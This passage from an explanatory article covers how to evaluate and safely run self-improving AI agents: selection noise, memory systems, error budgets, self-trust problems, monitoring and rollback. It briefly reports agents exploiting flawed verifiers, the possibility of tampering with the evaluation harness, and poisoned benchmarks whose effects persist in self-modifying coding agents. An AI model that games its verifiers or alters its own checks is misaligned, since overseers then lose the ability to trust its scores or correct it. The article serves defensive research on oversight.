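The 1.54 is the average highest value among ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The expected gain of the winning change is zero on a fresh set of tasks.

The 3.3 points are the typical difference between a parent's score and its child's in the Darwin Gödel Machine run that kept every working variant. He treats this as an upper limit on the noise, since some of the difference may have been real. The calculation also assumes the ten errors are independent. If all ten changes start from the same parent and share its one measured score, only the noise in their own scores matters, about 2.3 points each. The best would then appear to gain about 3.5 points.

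When changes have real effects, selection finds some of those too. If the real effects average zero but have a standard deviation s, and the noise has a standard deviation σ, then the real share of the winner's apparent gain is, on average,

s² ÷ (s² + σ²)

The study estimates s at about 6.4 points for the Darwin Gödel Machine. With σ at 3.3, the best of ten changes would appear to gain about 11.1 points, of which about 8.8 would be real. Selection can therefore improve an agent even when its changes do no good on average.

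Reusing a small test set can create much larger false gains. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and the loop kept the best of four rewrites if it beat the current version. The final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on held-out questions when the test set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it when the set had 256. In some loops that started from good instructions, test scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

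Stricter acceptance rules did not improve the final agents in these experiments. Hu and Tang also scored the first and latest versions on a separate set of 64 questions, which they never used to choose between versions. This removed the average bias from the reports, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

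Gideoni, Risi and Gal found the same problem in systems that search for better agent designs (*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, 2026). The chosen designs scored more than 10 points lower on a newer set of maths problems than on the set used to select them. Majority voting, which involved no search, dropped only about 5 points. To limit the effect of luck, the researchers suggest retesting the top 20% of designs on more runs before choosing one.

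A model can appear to learn even when it hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same model twice on 200 maths problems, with one answer per problem. The model seemed to learn six problems and forget nine.

A loop also makes many attempts, and extra attempts can raise a score without any learning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five rounds of harness changes with five separate attempts by an unchanged agent. On Terminal-Bench, the changed harness scored 67.4%, while letting the unchanged agent choose the best of its five attempts gave 72.3%. When both methods could use the official tests, the changed harness scored 69.7% and repeated attempts scored 82.0%. This comparison favours repeated attempts, because the tests picked out any attempt that passed. But in long games, changing the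 harness for each task beat repeated refinement under a fixed harness by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another.

### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Luck also affects what an agent remembers. Ye, Li and colleagues (*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, 2026) tested two memory systems with GPT-5-mini on three sets of web tasks. ReasoningBank stores general lessons, and Agent Workflow Memory stores the steps of successful runs. The researchers repeated every run three times and gave the systems the benchmark's verdict on each task, so no model had to guess whether a run had succeeded.

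In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more from run to run with memory than without it. On 180 tasks involving the coding site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The largest gap, 10.4 points, was on a group of only 48 tasks. With two other models, memory increased the variation in only about half of the comparisons, so the effect may depend on the model.

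The order of the tasks mattered more. WebArena's default order starts with easy tasks, and the agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of the early ones but on less than 40% after the first 150. This order may help a learning agent, because it builds its memory from successes before it reaches the harder tasks.

| WebArena condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% |
| ReasoningBank, default order | 56.3% |
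| ReasoningBank, first shuffled order | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank, second shuffled order | 50.7% |

In the default order, memory seemed to add 1.5 points, but even after three more runs of each agent, the researchers could not rule out chance. In the shuffled orders, it lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points. But on VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images, ReasoningBank's scores in both shuffled orders were slightly above those of the agent without memory. The reported scores without memory come from the default order, so running that agent in the shuffled orders would check whether earlier tasks had changed the websites in ways that affected later ones.

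Some of the stored lessons came from failures that never happened. In one task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day. The expected answer was "0", so the scorer marked the response wrong. The agent then stored a lesson about checking other accounts and guest purchases for missing orders.

An agent could also keep reusing a method that had worked by luck. When a map site failed to load directions, the agent estimated a driving time from the straight-line distance, happened to get the answer right, and saved the method as a reliable fallback. The earlier in a run the agent saved this method, the more often it used it later, which helps explain how small chance events can lead to large differences between runs.

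Ye and colleagues thought the memory-writing model knew too little about the tasks and the environment, so they gave it the scoring criteria and the results of each action. They also told it to avoid advice the agent couldn't use, such as calling programming interfaces from a browser. These changes recovered 2.9 of the 5.0 points lost in the first shuffled order and 1.1 of the 4.1 lost in the second. The researchers put the overall recovery at 31%, but it is about 44% when measured against the agent without memory. On either measure, the agent still did worse than it would have with no memory.

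### A minimum evaluation

A builder who wants to claim that an agent learned from its failures should compare at least three versions of it.

| Version | What it does |
|---|---|
| No memory | Starts every task with the original notes, code and weights |
| Real feedback | Runs the normal self-correction loop |
| Wrong feedback | Runs the same loop, but each review receives a failure report from an unrelated task |

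The wrong reports should have the same length and format as the real ones. If the loop has an acceptance rule, its scores should stay correct in both learning versions so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of bad guidance with the effect of bad selection. The version without memory should get a comparable amount of compute, for example by making several attempts and choosing one.

Each version needs several runs from start to finish, because retesting one finished agent does not show how differently its memory might have developed. If each repetition uses a new task order, and all three versions get the same orders, the builder can test the effect of order without extra runs. If real work arrives in a natural order, as expense claims do, the builder should test that order too.

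After each run, the builder should freeze the agent and score it on held-out tasks. These tasks should include new kinds of claims as well as variations on old ones. The builder should report the average score and the spread across runs, not just the best score.

Suppose ten runs of each version give these invented results on held-out claims, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs.

| Version | Result A | Result B |
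|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong feedback | 85% | 80% |
| Real feedback | 86% | 86% |

With ten runs per version, a difference of less than about 1.9 points could easily be chance, and with three runs that threshold would rise to about 4.5 points. In Result A, the loop clearly helps, but there is little evidence that the content of the failures mattered. The builder might get most of the gain from a page of general advice. In Result B, the improvement depends on real feedback, and that is much better evidence that the agent learned from its failures.

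These tests can be inexpensive. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one run through all 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-5-mini at about $25, so thirty runs would cost roughly $750, plus a little for writing and reading memories. If the loop also draws its target failures at random and logs every task result, the builder can calculate directedness from the same runs.

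## Keeping repeated self-modification reliable

An agent that learned from its failures this month can still get worse next month, because the loop keeps changing it. Even a strict acceptance test lets some harmful changes through, and the chance of having kept at least one grows with every change. When Tang and colleagues tested lessons before storing them, 3.6% of the stored lessons turned out to be harmful. If every accepted change carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one harmful change among k would be

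1 − (1 − 0.036)ᵏ

The chance is about 52% after 20 changes and 84% after 50, but it depends heavily on the rate. Tang and colleagues measured rates from 1.9% to 13.1% on individual benchmarks, which would put the chance after 20 changes between 32% and 94%.

Harmful changes are unlikely to be independent, so the true chance of at least one could be lower or higher. Suppose one loop in ten has a faulty verifier and keeps harmful changes at a rate of 36%, while the other loops keep none. The average rate is still 3.6%, but only about 10% of loops would have any harmful change after 50 changes, and those loops would have about 18 each. The rate could also rise over time, because a better agent has fewer improvements left to find and more of the changes that pass do so by luck. If it rose steadily from 3.6% to 10% over 50 changes, the chance of at least one harmful change would be about 97%.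 One bad change can also lead to others, as the taxi rule did, and two changes that are harmless alone can do damage together.

### Proving that a change helps

The Gödel machine, the theoretical program that the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after, would change its own code only after proving that the change helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher generates possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. The program then makes that rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the searcher. Leaving the code alone would let the program keep searching for a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile.

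These proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the program's code, the environment and the reward. The axioms can allow for chance, but they must still describe what might happen. For the expense agent, they would have to describe how a model with billions of weights responds to any claim, which claims employees might send, and what counts as a correct payment. Nobody can write such a description, let alone derive useful proofs from it.

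Gödel's incompleteness theorem also sets a limit in principle. It implies that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much about such improvements either. A more practical concern is that a mistake in the axioms can make a proof's conclusion wrong, just as a mistake in the verifier can make a test's result wrong.

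### Trusting a successor

A further difficulty arises when an agent changes the part of itself that will approve later changes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve successors much like themselves. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and it is considering a successor that also relies on proofs in T. The agent cannot check the successor's future proofs, because they don't exist yet. It needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves is true. For every statement X, it would have to prove in T that

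if T proves X, then X is true

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. If T can prove that sentence for some X, then T can prove X itself. A system that could prove it for every X could therefore also prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. The agent could still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor could only approve one that uses a still weaker system, and so on.

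*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem. The problem also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though positive results for such agents are still preliminary. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport consider an agent that chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once. They prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. They acknowledge that this agent makes only one decision, so it never really has to trust a later version of itself. For an agent that decides step by step, they had to assume in effect that the agent considers its own decisions good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

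A loop can avoid the self-trust problem by leaving every decision to a fixed test outside the agent. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, without limits on running time or the number of proposals, no program can both reject every change that is not an improvement and accept every available one that is. This is because a proposed change can behave differently depending on the test's decision, for example by doing harm only if the test accepts it. With limited evaluations and a known, finite number of proposals, a program can check them all and give a guarantee, but only about the measured score.

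### Giving the loop an error budget

A more realistic goal is to limit the chance of ever keeping a bad change to, say, 5%. The simplest method is to divide that 5% among the tests. This works even if the tests are not independent, because the chance that at least one accepts a bad change is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the 5% is split equally across 50 changes, each test can have at most a 0.1% chance of accepting a bad one.

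Smaller shares require more probes. For a lesson that fails in 5% of cases, 59 clean probes keep the chance of accepting it below 5%, but bringing that chance below 0.1% takes 135. The stricter test also rejects more good lessons. A lesson with a 1% failure rate passes all 135 probes only 26% of the time, compared with 55% for 59 probes.

The budget has to cover every change the loop tests, not just those it keeps. In one run, Tang and colleagues stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Dividing a 5% budget equally among all 380 would allow 0.013% per proposal, which would require 175 clean probes for each.

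A builder often doesn't know how many changes there will be. In that case the shares can shrink over time. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give one suitable rule, in which test number k gets

δ ÷ (k × (k + 1))

where δ is the whole budget. However many tests there are, the shares never add up to more than δ. The table shows what this means for a 5% budget and lessons that fail in 5% of cases.

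| Test | Equal shares over 50 tests | Shrinking shares, any number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1%, or 135 clean probes | 2.5%, or 72 clean probes |
| 10th | 0.1%, or 135 clean probes | 0.045%, or 151 clean probes |
| 50th | 0.1%, or 135 clean probes | 0.002%, or 212 clean probes |

The method that Wu and colleagues propose replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical comparison between the current agent and the changed one. It limits the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. This holds even if each proposal depends on earlier results, but it requires several conditions:

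- The loop fixes the change before it collects fresh evidence about it.
- It reserves each test's share of the budget before seeing any results, and a failed or interrupted test still counts.
- The measure of success stays the same throughout.
- The agent cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

The method does not guarantee any progress, since a loop that rejects everything also meets the limit.

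### Is a run-wide budget worth it?

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs that tuned a numerical method over 40 rounds. A quick screen on eight tasks kept at least one change that didn't improve the method in 76.5% of runs. The error budget prevented all such mistakes and slightly improved final performance, but it used about nine times as many evaluations as the quick screen. Testing each change at the 5% level, with no shared budget, also prevented every mistake and used slightly fewer evaluations than the error budget.

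The shared budget made more difference in four sets of synthetic runs, where it cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But it also rejected more of the useful changes, so final performance was worse in all four sets. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that had no effect, so it prevented very little harm.

Builders who can tolerate a few mistakes could limit the share of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of any bad change. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a method called TRUST. Subject to a fixed maximum, the error that it allows on the next test is

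α = ρ × B × (R + 1)

where B is the remaining budget, ρ is the fraction to spend on this test, and R is the number of changes accepted so far. Each accepted change therefore leaves room for a slightly easier test. A language model helps set ρ by judging how promising a change looks, but the guarantee doesn't depend on its judgement being right.

Gao and colleagues compared acceptance rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two models. Each run had 30 rounds and drew its tests from the same 200 examples. The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

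| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 points |
| Test each change separately (a method called PACE) | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| Limit the chance of any mistake in the run, first version | None accepted | 0 points |
| Limit the chance of any mistake in the run, second version | 0% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 points |

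The two strict versions, both based on the method from Wu and colleagues, together accepted only three changes across all runs. The rule of accepting any higher score finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST, even though nearly half of the changes it accepted were not improvements. Many of those changes probably made little difference. But the largest fall from an earlier score averaged 5.0 points under that rule, compared with 0.05 points under TRUST, and an agent in daily use would have made more mistakes during such a fall.

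TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings in the experiment, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes lower the score by 10 points or more. The guarantee also relies on a correction for reusing the same examples, and Gao and colleagues cannot yet calculate the right size for that correction from data. In one of the six settings, 23% of accepted changes were not improvements when the correction was removed, compared with 10% when it was used.

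On this evidence, testing each change on enough fresh cases brings most of the benefit. A run-wide limit makes more sense when a single mistake would do serious harm, such as accepting a change that lets the agent pay unverified accounts.

### Where the guarantees stop

Cai and colleagues offer a guarantee about total improvement as well as mistakes. Their rule calculates a minimum gain for each accepted change. If the chances of error at each step add up to at most 5%, then with 95% confidence the total improvement is at least the sum of those minimum gains. This holds even when later changes depend on earlier ones.

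Their rule also rejects every change once an agent is very good, because the agent has too little left to gain to outweigh the damage that the rule allows for. Measurement error lowers the success rate at which this happens. With an allowance of 2 points for damage and 1 point for error, no change can pass once the agent succeeds on about 97% of tasks. Running more evaluations would raise this limit by reducing the error, and so would measuring each change's actual losses instead of assuming the full 2 points.

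All these guarantees become less reliable if the agent's changes alter the work it receives. If the expense agent keeps refusing return fares, employees may stop claiming them, so recent claims will contain fewer cases that could expose the false rule. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, combines a shrinking error budget with a correction for such shifts, but leaves open whether the combination is safe. The test for harness changes was too slow to include in the main coding experiments, so the gains of four and five solved tasks out of 52 don't show whether that test works.

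### Failures that go unreported

Even a loop that never accepts a bad change can stop working well if its environment changes. The currency tool might start returning rates in a different format, or the company might revise its policy. The agent may be able to fix the problem, but only if something reports it.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether agents notice such failures. The main agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote programs that perform a task without calling a model at every step, then improved them over several rounds. Some program formats also required it to write checks on whatever the program relied on. The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment in ways that still left the task possible. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original score over ten episodes, and a miss when its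 checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.

The tasks were playing two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo) and a survival game (Craftax), managing the number of servers for an online service, and compiling a daily report from the apps in AppWorld. The researchers also tried a one-line outcome rule, which raised an alarm when the program's count of successes fell below half its normal level. In the table, a false alarm is one raised on a program that still worked after the change.

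| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | False alarms from own checks | False alarms from the outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 23% | 11% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| Servers | 25 | 64% | 8% | 13% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 0% | Not available |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 32% | 7% |

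The checks tended to test how something worked rather than whether the task was succeeding. In Seaquest, the player's submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check had nothing to test, and rescues fell to zero without triggering an alarm.

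Codex could repair most of these failures once someone called it. Without being told what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. In simulated ten-day deployments, failing Seaquest programs achieved 35% of their normal results if nobody called the agent, 46% if only their own checks could call it, and 86% if someone called it on the day of the change. A perfect repairer that depended on the same checks would have raised the 46% by only one percentage point.

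### Telling the agent what its checks are for

The instructions for most tasks had not explained that an alarm would bring the agent back to make repairs. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph saying that only a broken check would do so. In new sets of programs, Codex's misses fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues were still happening. In AppWorld, where a program can't directly check whether its report is correct, the new programs compared the answers from independent requests.

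The drop is large, but the remaining miss rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that reach 21% for Seaquest and 37% for AppWorld. Even with the explanation, three open models still missed 84% to 100% of AppWorld failures. Five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures across the wider study, so the rates could differ a lot with other changes.

The new checks missed fewer failures without raising many more false alarms. In Seaquest, they raised alarms on 10% of normal episodes and on 12% of programs that still worked after a change, compared with 11% for programs written without the explanation. In AppWorld, they raised no alarms on normal days, but alarms on programs that still worked rose from none to 9%. When the researchers asked Codex only for more coverage, telling it to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its Seaquest monitors caught every failure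 but also raised alarms on 99.8% of normal episodes.

In a self-correction loop, a false alarm can lead the agent to learn from an error that never happened. If an alarm went off on 10% of normal days, the agent would look for a nonexistent failure about three times a month, and it might "fix" something that worked. An alarm should therefore start an investigation that can end with no change. Codex was fairly good at such investigations. Using only the records, it judged the program to be failing in 94% of failing Seaquest episodes, and in only 9% of those where the change was harmless.

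### Running the loop day to day

The outcome monitor should run outside the agent, because the agent's own checks can share its mistakes. For the expense agent, the monitor could compare the numbers of refused claims, employee complaints and corrections by finance staff with their normal levels. When no outcome is visible, a person can inspect a random sample of the work.

Each change should create a new version of the agent, with a record of the version it came from, the failure that prompted the change, the test results and the share of the error budget used. Saved versions make it easier to find a harmful change. If the agent got worse during 50 changes, the builder can test the version halfway through, then keep halving the range that contains the harmful change. That takes about six comparisons, each with enough runs to rule out chance. This method works only if a single change caused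 the problem.

Removing the harmful change may not be enough. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) gave self-modifying coding agents a poisoned benchmark, and their tendency to write vulnerable code persisted through later rounds of modification. Suppose the builder of the expense agent finds after change 20 that change 12 was harmful. The builder should restore version 11 and retest each of changes 13 to 20 on it as a new proposal. These tests count against the same error budget, because a fresh budget after every rollback would remove the limit on mistakes.

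A single lesson may not need an immediate full rollback. Withdrawing it from use limits the damage while the builder looks for other changes that depended on it. The system built by Tang and colleagues withdraws a lesson after too many contrary results. Restoring an old version doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, so someone still has to find the refused taxi claims and pay them.

Finally, the agent should be able to edit only the parts that affect how it works, such as its notes, prompts and task code. The logging code, verifiers, hidden probes, acceptance rule, budget record and outcome monitor should be out of its reach. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), for example, agents can rewrite their whole method for finding mathematical proofs, but only the proof checker Lean, which runs in a part of the system they can't edit,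 decides whether a proof is correct.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent with similar limits on work that Lean cannot check. Agents and scorers run in separate, isolated environments, and the hidden test data never enters the agents' environment. The system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. It holds unusually large gains for review because they may come from tampering with the harness, and it can roll back every version. The main remaining weakness was in the verifiers that the operators wrote. Two had flaws that agents could exploit for a full iteration before the operators fixed them.
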